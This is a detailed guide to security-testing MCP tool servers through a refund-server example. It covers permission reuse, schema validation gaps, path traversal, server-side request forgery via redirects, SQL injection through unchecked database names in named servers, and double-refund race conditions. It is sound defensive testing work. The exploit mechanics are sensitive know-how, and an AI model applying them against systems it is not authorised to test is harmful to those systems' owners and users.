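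One call can't reveal the fault, because the server's behaviour depends on who called before. The tester restarts the refund server and sends the same export request three times:

| Server | Reader, after the restart | Administrator | Reader again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs no check | allows | allows | allows |
| Checks once and reuses the result | refuses | allows | allows |
| Ties permission to the caller | refuses | allows | refuses |

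Only the third call shows the difference between the last two servers. A script that worked through the permission table from left to right would miss that difference for this tool, because the administrator is in the last column and nobody calls after the administrator. If the company runs several copies of the server, each may store its own results, so the tester should send all three calls to the same copy.

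The researchers looked for this fault in 6,137 server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, drawn from two existing collections, MCPCollection and MCPZoo. Of these, 5,246 were in the lowest popularity group, with up to 50 stars on GitHub. An automated code analysis followed each tool from the arrival of a call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for an authorization check on the way. Where a check existed but its effect was unclear, the researchers ran the server and called the tool through a proxy, a program that relays requests. If the call succeeded without an authorization error, they counted the tool as open to callers under the existing permission.

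They classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4 percent, as insecure. The detailed counts are as follows:

| What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|
| Performs no check | 1,279 |
| Checks once, then reuses the result | 242 |
| Checks during calls, but only partly or from stored results | 1,639 |
| Checks correctly on every call | 2,554 |

The last row is the study's closest approximation to a count of servers that tie permission to the caller. The three insecure rows add up to 3,160, more than the 2,846 insecure servers, so some servers apparently belong to more than one row. The percentages published with these counts fit a total of 5,400 classified servers, which leaves 737 of the 6,137 in neither group. Of the 5,400, 52.7 percent are classified as insecure.

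It is also unclear how many servers would fail only on the third call. The researchers say reusing the result of one check is more common than performing no check, but their strict count of servers that do this is 242. Some of the 1,639 servers with partial checks must behave similarly, so the number could be from 242 to almost 1,900.

In a sample test, the analysis detected 92.3 percent of authorization checks in Python projects and 90.1 percent in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, so some servers in the first row probably do have a check. Its false positive rate for authorization was 4 to 5 percent, which would make some insecure servers look safe. Even among the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars, the study found only 23 secure.

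The researchers recommend creating a separate session for each caller during MCP's `initialize` step and checking every call against that session. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed both the step and the sessions, so this advice applies only to older versions.

### Local servers

A stdio server with a single user may reasonably have no way to tell callers apart. The study counted such servers and used its proxy to call them as if they were remote. Its list of sensitive operations also includes ordinary network requests, so a server that fetches public weather reports could count as insecure. The 46.4 percent is therefore better read as the share of projects that would be unsafe if several people could call them, a larger group than the servers strangers can reach today.

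To test permissions on a local database server, the tester starts it with read-only credentials and calls a tool that writes to the database, then restarts it with full credentials and repeats the call. If the database refuses the first call, the credentials provide the control, and whoever installs the server must supply read-only ones.

To test a server that reads files, the tester should plant a file outside the permitted folder that the user's own account can read, then ask the server to read it. If the account couldn't read the file, the operating system might refuse the request, and the tester would mistake that for the server's path check working.

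Several conversations may also share one local server. Alexander notes that the host application decides whether to start a new process for each conversation or one for the whole application. If conversations share a server that keeps a database connection open, a second conversation might be able to use the first one's connection. The tester can open a connection in one conversation and try to query it from another. If the conversations should be separate, the server can return a handle for each connection, although without authentication anyone who has the handle can use it.

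Local servers that use HTTP are open to more callers, because other programs on the computer can send them requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that such servers require a token or restrict access in some other way. The tester can log in to the same computer under a second user account and call a tool without a token, and the server should refuse the call.

A program that supports both kinds of connection needs testing in the mode the company will use. Lawrence reports that Apollo's server uses stdio by default, where its token and scope checks never run, and that it will not start if someone configures those checks in that mode. An environment variable can override the mode set in the configuration file, so the tester should check which mode the running server is using before recording any result.

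## Arguments outside the permitted range

In the last six of the 24 calls that the refund server should refuse, only the arguments are wrong. A support agent with a valid token calls a permitted tool on an order from the agent's own shop.

| Limit | Refund calls that break it | Can the input schema express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Form: the type of each argument, and which fields are present | `"40.00"` as text; an undeclared field | Yes |
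| Value: which amounts, dates, files or addresses are acceptable | 0.00; -5.00; 200.01 | Amounts yes, the others often only in part |
| State: what happened before this call | A third refund of 200.00 on order A-1002 | No |

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that insufficient input validation was the most common cause of the flaws it analysed, ahead of access-control mistakes. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs but doesn't explain how. The paper recommends adding mandatory rules on permitted values, lengths and characters. Such rules would catch malformed arguments and some forbidden values, but not arguments that are invalid only because of the system's current state.

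### Missing, extra and mistyped fields

To test the form of a refund call, the tester starts from an allowed refund of 40.00 and changes one thing at a time. Besides the text value and the undeclared field, two calls that each leave out a required field are worth adding, because software often fills gaps with default values. If the default amount were the order's full value, a call without an amount could refund the whole order.

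A schema change can accidentally make a tool accept undeclared fields. Since the July 2026 revision, developers can write input schemas with the full vocabulary of JSON Schema 2020-12, including alternatives such as "either these fields or those". The line `"additionalProperties": false` allows only fields declared beside it, so it rejects fields declared inside the alternatives. A developer who deletes the line to make calls work again also lets in every undeclared field. The developer should instead replace it with `"unevaluatedProperties": false`, which takes the alternatives into account. The tester should repeat the undeclared-field test whenever the schema changes.

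A schema can also refer to a definition stored elsewhere. Suppose the company keeps the maximum of 200.00 in a shared file on its network. The specification forbids implementations from fetching such files automatically, and recommends rejecting any schema containing a reference they can't resolve. A server that ignored the missing definition would accept any amount, and the call for 200.01 would reveal this.

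Programs can generate most tests of an argument's form. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use changing MCP servers, has a language model read a tool's schema and write calls that test minimum and maximum values, text length limits and missing fields. The model labels each call with its expected result, success or a validation error. These calls can show whether a server enforces its schema, but the server's owner still has to confirm that the limits in the schema are right.

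### Checks missing from the software kits

Most developers rely on a software kit to check protocol messages. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript kits with the 2025-11-25 revision of MCP, the one before the current revision. They examined the protocol's own fields, such as a client's name, not the arguments of particular tools.

The program MCPGuard extracts limits from the protocol's machine-readable schema and compares them with the checks in each kit. For example, the schema restricts a field called `costPriority` to numbers from 0 to 1, but the Python kit declared it as an ordinary number and accepted 1001.0. For rules that exist only in the specification's text, MCPGuard selects the functions in the kit that seem relevant and asks GPT-5.5 three times whether a required check is missing. It then tests the suspected gaps by building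 messages that break the rule or by examining more of the source code.

The comparison with the schema produced 44 suspected gaps, of which 27 were real. The language model produced 39, of which 5 were real. The others were often false alarms because another part of the kit performed the check. Of the 32 confirmed gaps, 13 are in the Python kit and 19 are in the TypeScript kit. Seven occur in both kits and are counted twice, so there are 25 different gaps. Of the 27 found through the schema, 21 concern formats, mainly in fields for web addresses and other identifiers, where a kit accepted malformed text.

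The official conformance framework ran 42 checks on each kit and found none of these gaps. It mainly sends well-formed messages, and a client built on the same kit may block a malformed message before sending it. Sun and colleagues therefore used a raw client, which sends HTTP requests without an MCP kit, to probe 32 public servers built in TypeScript, including some run by Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Each probe was a single malformed message.

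| Malformed value | Accepted | Rejected | Looked up and not found | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's website address, sent in the opening handshake | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Address of the client's icon, sent in the handshake | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifier of a resource to read | 1 | 15 | 5 | 11 |

The 64 acceptances in the handshake matter little for security by themselves. Both values describe the client, and servers shouldn't base security decisions on what a client reports about itself. The current revision has no handshake, and a client may leave this information out. A malformed address would matter if the server downloaded the icon or displayed the address on an administrator's web page. To check for downloads, the tester can supply an icon address they own and see whether a request arrives.

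Resource identifiers matter more because a server uses them to find data. Resources are files or other data that a server offers for reading, separately from its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) requires servers to validate every resource identifier and make file paths safe. Of the 21 servers that handled resource requests, 15 rejected the malformed identifier. Five searched for it and reported that it didn't exist. They disclosed nothing, but the bad value had reached the code that retrieves data. One server accepted the identifier, which is the most worrying result, although Sun and colleagues don't report what it returned. A script that counted every error as a refusal would have recorded 20 passes instead of 15.

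The 32 servers came from a public directory and aren't a random sample. The kits have also changed since Sun and colleagues finished their tests in July. A company can't infer its own server's behavior from these results, but it can test the server with the same malformed requests.

### Rules that a schema cannot express

Some limits depend on facts that aren't in the request. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal that MCP has since adopted as SEP-1303, gives the example of a tool that books flights. An input schema can require the departure date to be written as two digits, two digits and four digits, separated by slashes, but it can't require the date to be in the future, because that depends on when the call arrives. The server should accept 12/12/2026 on 5 December 2026 and refuse it on 13 December.

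The tester sends yesterday's date, today's and tomorrow's. The script should work out the dates when it runs, since a fixed date in the paired allowed call would eventually fall in the past. The owner may need to decide whether today's date is allowed. If the server interprets it as midnight at the start of the day, a check for future dates will refuse a flight that leaves this evening. The date may also be different for the server and the caller if they are in different time zones.

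The digit pattern also accepts 99/99/2027, which isn't a date. The example code in the proposal refuses dates earlier than now. In JavaScript, comparing an invalid date with the current time gives `false`, so this check could accept 99/99/2027 unless the function that reads the date rejects it first. A safer check accepts a date only if it is later than now. The same applies to amounts, because some programs accept the special value "not a number", for which the comparison "greater than 200.00" is also false.

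Developers can now put more of a business rule into the schema. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, built two versions of a demonstration bank-transfer tool that requires an approval code for transfers above 10,000. One version states the rule only in a description, and the other contains it as a condition in the schema. Caldeira sent both versions a transfer of 12,500 without a code. The version with the schema condition refused the call before it reached the ledger, the program that records transfers. The other version passed the call to the ledger, which refused it.

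The schema in the demonstration also contains the correct code, so any client can read it. Caldeira uses the code as a placeholder and says that a real system should verify approvals on the server. A schema can require a code, but it can't establish that somebody approved the transfer. The tester should request a transfer of 12,500 with a correctly formatted code that nobody issued, and then with a real code issued for a different transfer. Two transfers of 6,250 would avoid the condition, so the owner has to decide whether the rule applies to each transfer or to a day's total.

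### Files, web addresses and queries

A schema can't easily limit file locations because a path's text doesn't always show where it leads. Suppose the refund company adds a tool, `read_receipt`, that returns files from a folder called `receipts`. As with a local file server, the tester places a readable file outside the folder. The tester also places one inside it, and gives each file a different random phrase as a harmless marker. If the outside file's phrase appears anywhere in a reply, including an error message, the server has disclosed that file.

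The tester first requests the inside file, as the paired allowed call. Separate requests then try to reach the outside file by its full location, by its location relative to the permitted folder, and through a link to it that the tester has placed inside that folder. The tester should also plant a file in a neighbouring folder called `receipts-old`, to catch code that checks only whether a location starts with `receipts`.

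*VIPER-MCP* (2026), which analysed 39,884 repositories of MCP servers, found that path checks work only when the server makes them after all transformations of the path. A server that checks the path and then decodes it or follows a link may open a different file from the one it checked. The tester should therefore also send the path in encoded form. If the server offers the same files as resources, the tester should repeat each of these tests with a resource request, which may run through different code. To test a tool that writes files, the tester asks it to create an empty file outside the permitted folder, then checks whether the file exists.

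Web addresses need similar tests. Suppose another new tool, `attach_photo`, downloads a customer's photo of damaged goods and should accept only addresses on the company's own upload site. Without that limit, a caller could use the refund server to reach machines inside the company's network that the caller can't contact directly. The tester sets up their own web server, which logs every request, and asks the tool to download a photo from it. The tool should refuse, and the log should stay empty. If the tool refuses but the log has an entry, the refund server requested the photo before checking the address.

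An empty log could also mean that the tester's web server was unreachable. The tester can rule this out by adding the address to the permitted list on a test copy of the tool server and repeating the call, which should then appear in the log.

A permitted address can also lead somewhere that isn't permitted. To test this, the tester sets up a page on a test copy of the upload site that redirects to the tester's address, then gives the tool that page's address. The server has to check the redirect's destination as well. Another test uses a domain name that the tester owns and points at a stand-in machine inside the test network. The stand-in has only a marker page, so the test doesn't touch any real internal service.

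Some tools accept whole database queries and should allow only certain types, such as queries that read from approved tables. A schema can require the query to be text, but checking a query's first word or length doesn't reliably show what it will do. The tester creates a marker table that the caller shouldn't be able to read and a second, empty table. One call tries to read the marker table, and another tries to add a row to the empty one. The server should refuse both, and the empty table should still have no rows. The tester pairs these with an ordinary query on an approved table, which the server should allow.

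According to *VIPER-MCP*, the strongest protection against injected commands is to pass the caller's values separately from the command, so that the system never interprets them as instructions. The server then doesn't have to judge whether the text is safe. Databases generally don't accept table or database names this way, so the server needs a list of permitted names and should refuse all others.

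### Three database servers with missing checks

Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, used an automated AI tool to review about 300 official MCP servers. The researchers looked at how the servers authenticate callers and pass commands to the systems behind them. They reported flaws in the servers for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS, which connect AI applications to databases.

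The Doris server checked callers' tokens and the text of their queries. But its function for running queries also took a database name, which it put in front of the query without checking. The query check examined only the first part of the combined text, so a caller could put commands in the database name and run them on the database. Versions up to 0.6 have the flaw, and Apache issued a fix in December 2025.

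StarTree's Pinot server accepted HTTP calls from anyone who could reach it, and it checked only that queries began with `SELECT`, the keyword for reading data. Akamai reports a severity score of 10.0 out of 10 for versions up to 1.1.0. StarTree then added optional OAuth login, which reduces the danger, but the weak query check remained in the code.

One part of the Alibaba RDS server searches stored descriptions of database tables, and anyone who can reach it can use it without logging in. The descriptions may include the names and structure of private tables. Alibaba decided not to fix the flaw, so it affects all versions.

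| Server | Negative test that would have exposed the flaw | What the tester checks besides the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | A valid token, a permitted query, and a database name that contains a character no database name may have | The database's log contains no command from this call |
| Apache Pinot, login | A permitted query without a token | The database's log contains no query |
| Apache Pinot, query limit | A valid token and a read of a marker table outside the caller's permissions | The marker appears nowhere in the reply |
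| Alibaba RDS | A search for a planted table description, without a token | The description appears nowhere in the reply |

For Doris, a tester who varied only the `query` argument would have exercised the existing check without finding that another was missing. Every argument that reaches the database needs its own test, even one that looks like a simple name. Before the Pinot query test, the tool's owner has to decide which tables each caller may read. If the tool is meant to let any logged-in analyst query everything, the read being tested is allowed.

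Three servers out of about 300 is one percent, but Akamai doesn't give a rate for flaws in MCP servers or say how many its tool might have missed. It describes the three as representative of a wider problem. Its advice to give servers only the database permissions they need would limit the damage from all four faults, because no query can return the contents of a table that the server's database account can't access.

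### The running total of refunds

To test the limit on total refunds, the tester has to track the total across calls. Order A-1002, worth 500.00, starts with 200.00 already refunded.

| Refund requested | Already refunded | Total if paid | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 200.00 | 200.00 | refuse, below the minimum |
| 0.01 | 200.00 | 200.01 | allow |
| 200.01 | 200.01 | 400.02 | refuse, above the maximum |
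| 200.00 | 200.01 | 400.01 | allow |
| 200.00 | 400.01 | 600.01 | refuse, above the order's value |
| 100.00 | 400.01 | 500.01 | refuse, above the order's value |
| 99.98 | 400.01 | 499.99 | allow |
| 0.01 | 499.99 | 500.00 | allow |
| 0.01 | 500.00 | 500.01 | refuse, above the order's value |

The tester also requests refunds of 0.02 and 199.99 to cover every value around the limits on a single refund. These requests use a separate order worth 500.00 so that they don't use up the money left on A-1002.

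The third refund of 200.00 catches a server that never adds up refunds. It also catches one that compares only the earlier refunds with the order's value, because 400.01 is still less than 500.00. But the call exceeds the limit by 100.01, so it can't reveal small mistakes in how the server applies the limit. The last four rows, which aren't in the permission table, test the limit to the cent. A server that rounded totals to whole units would wrongly refund the 100.00, and one that required the total to stay below the order's value would refuse to refund the last cent.

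Many programming languages store decimal fractions only approximately, which can make a server refuse a valid call. Adding 0.1 three times typically gives 0.30000000000000004, so a server might refuse the third refund of 0.10 on an order worth 0.30. The tester can check for this error by making these three refunds. Storing money as a whole number of cents avoids it.

### Two refunds at the same moment

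All the calls in the table arrive one after another. Suppose order A-1003 is worth 120.00 and has no refunds, and two calls arrive together, each for 80.00. The server could handle them like this:

1. The first call reads the earlier refunds and finds 0.00.
2. The second call does the same and also finds 0.00.
3. Both pass the check, because 80.00 is less than 120.00.
4. The server pays both and records the refunds afterwards.

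The customer receives 160.00 for an order worth 120.00, although the server checked the limit each time. PortSwigger's *All learning materials*, a syllabus for security testers, calls this a limit overrun race condition. It can happen without an attacker, for example if two support agents handle the same complaint.

Neither call is forbidden by itself, so the permission table can't mark one of them "refuse". Either call may succeed, but the other should then be refused, and the total should be 80.00 in both the order and the payment service's records.

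Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, measured how often two requests could spend the same payment token. Sample code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents make payments, checked that a token was unused, made the payment and only then marked the token as used. Louck reproduced the part that stores tokens and ran 200 trials of each setup. With one server process, a token could not be spent twice, because the process finished each request before starting the next. With two processes, the double payment succeeded in 30 percent of trials when 0.1 milliseconds passed between checking the token and marking it as used, and in 57 percent when 2 milliseconds passed. When both requests started at the same time, it succeeded in every trial.

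A test on a developer's laptop, where the server may run as a single process, can therefore pass while the live system has the fault. The tester needs at least two processes, preferably in the same arrangement as on the live system. One attempt isn't enough either. If each pair of calls exposes the fault with probability p, the number of pairs needed for a 99 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

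```text
n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)
```

This gives 13 pairs for p = 0.30, 6 for p = 0.57 and 459 for p = 0.01. A tester usually doesn't know p but can raise it by widening the gap between the check and the write. For example, if the stand-in for the payment service waits two seconds before answering, a server that records refunds only after payment will leave a gap of at least two seconds, and the calls will almost certainly overlap.

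The remedy is to check the limit and record the refund in one step. For a refund of 80.00, the server could send the database this command:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 80.00
WHERE id = 'A-1003' AND refunded + 80.00 <= worth;
```

The database changes the row only if the condition holds, and makes one change to a row at a time. The other call then changes nothing because 80.00 is already recorded, and the server refuses it. The server pays only after a successful change, and must subtract the amount it added if the payment fails. To test this, the tester makes the stand-in payment service report a failure, then repeats the refund, which should succeed.

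Louck tested a remedy of the same kind, a program that sits in front of payment services. When three requests for 60 units each arrived together on a budget of 100, one succeeded and two failed. The lock in this version works only within one process, so Louck also ran four copies that shared one store of records, and saw no double payments in 200 trials.

### Too many calls per minute

The MCP specification requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls but gives no number, so the owner has to set one. Suppose each caller may issue 10 refunds per minute. The tester, acting as the support agent, sends 11 refunds of 0.01 within a few seconds. The first 10 should succeed and the 11th should fail. A minute later, the same call should succeed, which shows that the rate limit caused the refusal, not a limit on the order.

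The tester should then check who shares the allowance. While the support agent is blocked, the administrator's refund should still go through. The support agent should stay blocked after getting a fresh token, or anyone could avoid the limit by logging in again.

The count may also go wrong when the company runs several copies of the server. MCP no longer ties a client to one copy, so if three copies each keep their own count, a caller may be able to make 30 refunds in a minute instead of 10. To check, the tester sends 31 calls through the route ordinary clients use, so that they spread over the copies. Sending 11 calls to one copy would miss the fault. Counts can also have the same race condition as refund totals, so the tester should send 20 calls at once and confirm that no more than 10 succeed.

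A gateway can apply the limit instead by counting requests for each tool name in the `Mcp-Name` header, as Model Context Protocol suggests. Calls that reach the server by another route would not count toward the limit. The owner should also decide what "per minute" means. If the count restarts at the beginning of each clock minute, a caller can make 10 refunds at 09:00:59 and 10 more at 09:01:00.

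Rate limits can also cause false passes in other tests. A script that sends calls quickly as the same support agent may reach the limit partway through, and the server will then refuse every call, even if the check being tested doesn't work. The tester should run the rate tests last or slow the script down.

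## Telling a real refusal from a call that merely failed

When a negative test returns an error, the cause may be an outage, a misspelt tool name or an exceeded rate limit. The tester needs more evidence than the error before marking the test as passed.

### What a passing test must show

Take the support agent's attempt to refund 40.00 on shop B's order B-2001. The tester can mark the test as passed if all of these hold:

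1. The reply is of the kind that the tester wrote down for this call beforehand.
2. The order's refund total and the payment service's records are the same as before the call.
3. The reply contains none of shop B's data.
4. The server's log has an entry that names the support agent, `issue_refund` and the shop check.
5. The paired allowed call, a refund of 40.00 on order A-1001 by the same agent, succeeds just before or after.

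The tester plants a marker for leaked data here too, by giving the customer on order B-2001 an invented name that nobody could guess. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written security fixes, uses such markers because their appearance proves that someone read the record without permission. A reply without the marker might still contain the customer's address, so each sensitive field should have its own marker.

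The search has to cover everything the server sent. A server may stream progress messages before its final reply, and any of these could contain the name. Apollo GraphQL's *Error Handling* describes a server that sets `isError: true` when a query partly succeeds, then returns the errors along with whatever data the query produced. The same server removes fields marked private from the main part of a reply but keeps them in its metadata. A script that stopped reading at `isError: true` would miss both the data and the private fields.

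Comparing replies can't show whether a forbidden change happened. The benchmark therefore inspects the database after each call and checks whether the change is visible through the application. On the refund server, the tester reads the refund total from the database and then looks up the order as a shop B caller. If the server hands payments to a background queue, the tester should check again after the queue has run.

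The commands a server sends to its database are further evidence of whether it refused a call. *BACFuzz* (2025), a tool that searches web applications for missing access checks, examines the SQL queries an application sends to see whether a forbidden access reached the database. If the refund server sends a command to change B-2001 and the database rejects it, no money moves, but the server's own check is missing. A query that only reads B-2001 is not a fault here, because the server has to look up the order to find out which shop owns it.

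For the log, the refund server could write an entry like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:14:02Z",
  "trace": "9c1d5e7a40b2438fa6e0d17c25f8b3e4",
  "caller": "support-agent-shop-a",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "order": "B-2001",
  "decision": "refuse",
  "reason": "order belongs to another shop"
}
```

The tester can choose the trace number and send it in `traceparent`, a field that Model Context Protocol reserves in the request's `_meta` for following one request through several systems. If the refund server passes the number on, the tester can search the payment service's log for it too. The logged reason for a failure matters most, because metrics may not separate a refusal from a breakdown. Apollo's server, for example, records `success=false` in its metrics for every result marked `isError: true`. If a server logs no reasons, the tester must rely on the paired allowed call and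 on having changed only one thing between the two calls.

The tester checks the paired call in the same way but expects the opposite results. The refund on A-1001 counts as a success only if the records show that the server paid 40.00, regardless of the reply. The tester then restores the order so that the next test starts from the same total.

### The expected replies

The specification defines different replies for different faults. In the table, an error code is a number in a JSON-RPC error message, and `WWW-Authenticate` is an HTTP header containing information a client can use to obtain a suitable token.

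| Reason for the refusal | HTTP status | Rest of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, invalid or expired token | 401 | `WWW-Authenticate` header with the location of the login information |
| Token without the required scope | 403 | `WWW-Authenticate` header with `insufficient_scope` and the scopes needed |
| Headers that don't match the body | 400 | Error code -32020 |
| Unsupported protocol version | 400 | Error code -32022 |
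| Required `_meta` field missing | 400 | Error code -32602 |
| Unknown method | 404 | Error code -32601 |
| Unknown tool | Not stated in the rules for tools | Error code -32602 |
| Bad argument value or broken business rule | 200 | A normal result with `isError: true` |

For the refund server, the nine calls without valid credentials should therefore return 401, the three without the right scope should return 403, and the six with bad arguments should return 200. The remaining six, for shop B's records, could fall under either of two Model Context Protocol rules. Its authorization rules assign status 403 to "insufficient permissions", while its rules for tools put business logic errors inside the result. The owner has to choose one, and the tester writes it into the permission table.

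A correct refusal of 200.01 might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 9,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Refund refused: the maximum is 200.00." }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The HTTP status is 200 because the message arrived and the server answered it. The status would also be 200 if the server had paid the refund. A script that checks only the status, and counts only a number in the 400s as a refusal, would report six faults on a correct server. If the tester then changed the expected status to 200 to stop these false reports, the script would pass a server that paid the 200.01 refund.

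The tester also has to check the `resultType` field. The value `input_required` means the server needs more information before it can finish the call. Suppose the refund server answers the request for 200.01 by asking the user to confirm the amount. No money has moved, but the server hasn't refused either. The tester has to send the confirmation to find out whether the server refuses the call.

The code -32602 has several meanings, as the table shows, and under the current revision it also covers a resource that doesn't exist. A tester who calls the hidden tool `debug_reset_order` and receives -32602 still has to read the message text, because the error might mean that the tool is unknown or that the tester forgot a `_meta` field.

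### Why older servers answer differently

Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, caused 21 failures on ten live servers, all of which used protocol versions from 2025. Eight came back as JSON-RPC errors and ten as results with `isError: true`. The other three looked like successes, and only their text reported a failure. Only five of the ten calls to a nonexistent tool returned -32602, as did three of the ten calls with bad arguments. The sample is small, and Mehan saw the replies after a client library had processed them, so these counts don't show how common each form is.

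One cause is the old wording of the rules. According to Model Context Protocol, the June 2025 revision classed "invalid arguments" as a protocol error and "invalid input data" as a tool execution error, and developers read this in different ways. SEP-1303 settled on tool execution errors, which models can use to correct themselves. Software kits also handled errors in their own ways. In February 2026, the developer kaigritun (2026) proposed a fix for the official TypeScript kit, which answered a call to an unknown tool with a result marked `isError: true` that contained the text "MCP error -32602".

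The July 2026 revision also renumbered some codes. Model Context Protocol lists -32002 as the old code for a missing resource. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the C# kit's documentation still showed -32001, the draft number for a header mismatch.

An older server may answer every request from a modern test script with status 400 because it expects a handshake first, and all 24 negative tests would then appear to pass. The tester can check for this beforehand by sending `server/discover`, which every server on the current revision must answer with the versions it supports. If the reply is a 400 with an empty or unfamiliar body, Model Context Protocol advises clients to treat the server as an older one and start with the handshake.

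If an older server correctly refuses a call but uses an older form of refusal, the control has worked. The tester should record the difference in form separately, because it affects clients but not the company's money.

### The disagreement over missing scopes

When the reader tries to issue a refund, the MCP specification recommends a 403 whose challenge header contains `insufficient_scope` and the missing scope, `refunds:write`. The client can then ask the user to approve a wider token. In OpenAI's *Authentication*, a guide to connecting MCP servers to ChatGPT, the server instead returns an ordinary result with `isError: true` and puts the same challenge in a metadata field named `mcp/www_authenticate`. Without that field, ChatGPT doesn't show its sign-in prompt for the tool.

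In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer pointed out the conflict and asked which method to follow. In *ChatGPT does not re-trigger OAuth on 401 + WWW-Authenticate*, another developer reported that ChatGPT responded to a standard 401 by telling the user in text to sign in again, without opening the sign-in prompt. That is one person's experience, but it explains why a developer might prefer the result form.

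The disagreement has narrowed but remains. OpenAI's guidance, which already refers to the July 2026 revision, asks for a 401 with the usual header when a token fails verification. For tool-level sign-in, it still requires the error inside the result. Its example of that error is for a request with no token, for which the specification prescribes a 401.

The specification is less strict about missing scopes than about expired tokens. A MUST applies to its table of status codes, including 403, but the detailed rule on missing scopes uses SHOULD. Because SHOULD allows exceptions, a server that puts scope errors inside the result can claim to follow the detailed rule.

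The owner has to pick one form for all clients, because the protocol doesn't verify the client's name and a server can't sensibly use it to switch between forms. If the refund company's staff use ChatGPT, the owner may choose the result form, and the three scope tests should then expect status 200. The reader's refund isn't paid under either form, but with the result form, a gateway or dashboard that counts status codes would record the attempt as a successful call.

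The tester should also check the scope named in the challenge. If the challenge names `customers:export` when the call needs `refunds:write`, a client that follows it will request a permission the call doesn't need.

### False passes

In each of the following cases the tester sees an error, and the control under test did not cause it.

| What went wrong | What the tester sees | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
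| The server is down | No connection, or a status in the 500s | The paired allowed call fails too |
| A service behind the server is down | Often a result with `isError: true` | The paired allowed call fails too |
| The caller has reached the rate limit | Status 429 or an error in the result | The reason in the log; the same call a minute later |
| The tester mistyped the tool's name | Error code -32602 | A permitted caller gets the same error |
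| The request lacks a required `_meta` field | Status 400 and error code -32602 | The paired call, built from the same template, fails |
| A gateway refused the call | A status in the 400s, perhaps with no JSON-RPC message | The server's log has no entry |
| The server acted first and failed afterwards | Any error | The order or the payment record has changed |

An outage behind the server is the easiest of these to mistake for a refusal. Apollo's server returns `isError: true` with a line of text when it can't reach the service that holds the data. It uses the same field when the arguments don't fit the schema. A script that checks only `isError` would therefore mark the test of the 200.01 refund as passed even if the payment service was offline.

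If a gateway refuses the call, the server's own check remains untested, which matters if the assistants in the shops can connect to the server directly. The reply can help show which one refused. A server that rejects mismatched headers must include error code -32020, but a gateway may return only the status. Servers should also put their name and version in the metadata of every result, so a result without them is worth checking. The server's own log is the strongest evidence of where the call was refused.

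The failure in the last row of the table is the most expensive, because the customer gets the money despite the error. If the script, or the HTTP library beneath it, automatically repeats failed requests, the customer may get the money twice. Mehan found that none of the 21 failure results included information on whether the call was safe to repeat, and the current revision has no standard field for this. The tester should turn automatic retries off and check the payment records before sending anything again.

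A timeout is not a refusal either. When a client closes the connection, the server is supposed to treat that as a cancellation and stop work as soon as practical, which may be after the payment has gone through. The tester should mark the test as inconclusive, check the records and run it again on a fresh order.

### False alarms

A negative test can also appear to fail when the server did nothing wrong. Most often, this happens because the server returns a 200 status with an error inside it. The three failures that Mehan found reported as successes are harder to detect. If `find_order` returns "No matching orders" and `isError: false` for a request for B-2001, a script that checks only `isError` will report that the reader saw shop B's order. The planted name is missing from the reply, which shows that the reader didn't see the order.

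Default output can cause similar false alarms. For a request about shop B, `export_customers` might return a file containing only column headings. A script that treats any file as a leak would raise an alarm, although the server disclosed no customer data.

Some cases need a decision from the owner. Suppose the server ignores the shop named in the request and always exports the caller's own customer list. An administrator at shop A who asks for shop B's list then receives shop A's. No data leaks, but the permission table requires a refusal, and an assistant could present shop A's customers as shop B's. The tester should report this as a different fault from a missing shop check.

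Client software can also make a correct refusal look like a failed control. After a 403 for a missing scope, a client that acts for a user should try to obtain a wider token and repeat the call. If the login service grants `refunds:write` to the reader, the tester may see only the successful second attempt. The refund server correctly refused the first call, but the tester still needs to find out why the login service gave a reader that scope. Sending a raw request without a client library lets the tester check the server's refusal separately from the login service's decision.

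A success message is also weak evidence that a call worked. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* records servers that behaved incorrectly but still returned well-formed success replies. Alerts from automated tools therefore need a person to check them. Zhou and colleagues' alerts needed this check, since 54 of the 379 were false.

### How much an error should reveal

A detailed error helps an honest assistant correct its call, but it also helps an intruder plan the next one. How much the detail helps depends on the fault. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) made tool calls fail in 168 simulated tasks and gave five OpenAI models different error texts. The models could act only through each task's tools. Xu and Wu counted a model as having recovered if the task ended in the correct state.

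| Fault | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and the right next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Expired credentials | 61% | 82% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% |

When the mistake was in the model's own call, the wording made almost no difference, because the model could see what it had sent and fix it. Detail mattered when the cause lay outside the call. The experiment included no case like the limit on total refunds, where the model can't see the earlier refunds, so its result for malformed values may not apply to that rule.

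The row on missing permission is useful for refusals that are meant to be final. In the experiment, the model could fix the fault by logging in again. The reader at shop A can't, and the company wants the assistant to stop. Models told only the cause stopped in at least 89 percent of the trials on missing permissions and rate limits. "This account may not issue refunds" is therefore a better message for the reader's refund than one that suggests signing in again. It's probably also better than "Operation failed", since models given that text often repeated a call that had hit a rate limit.

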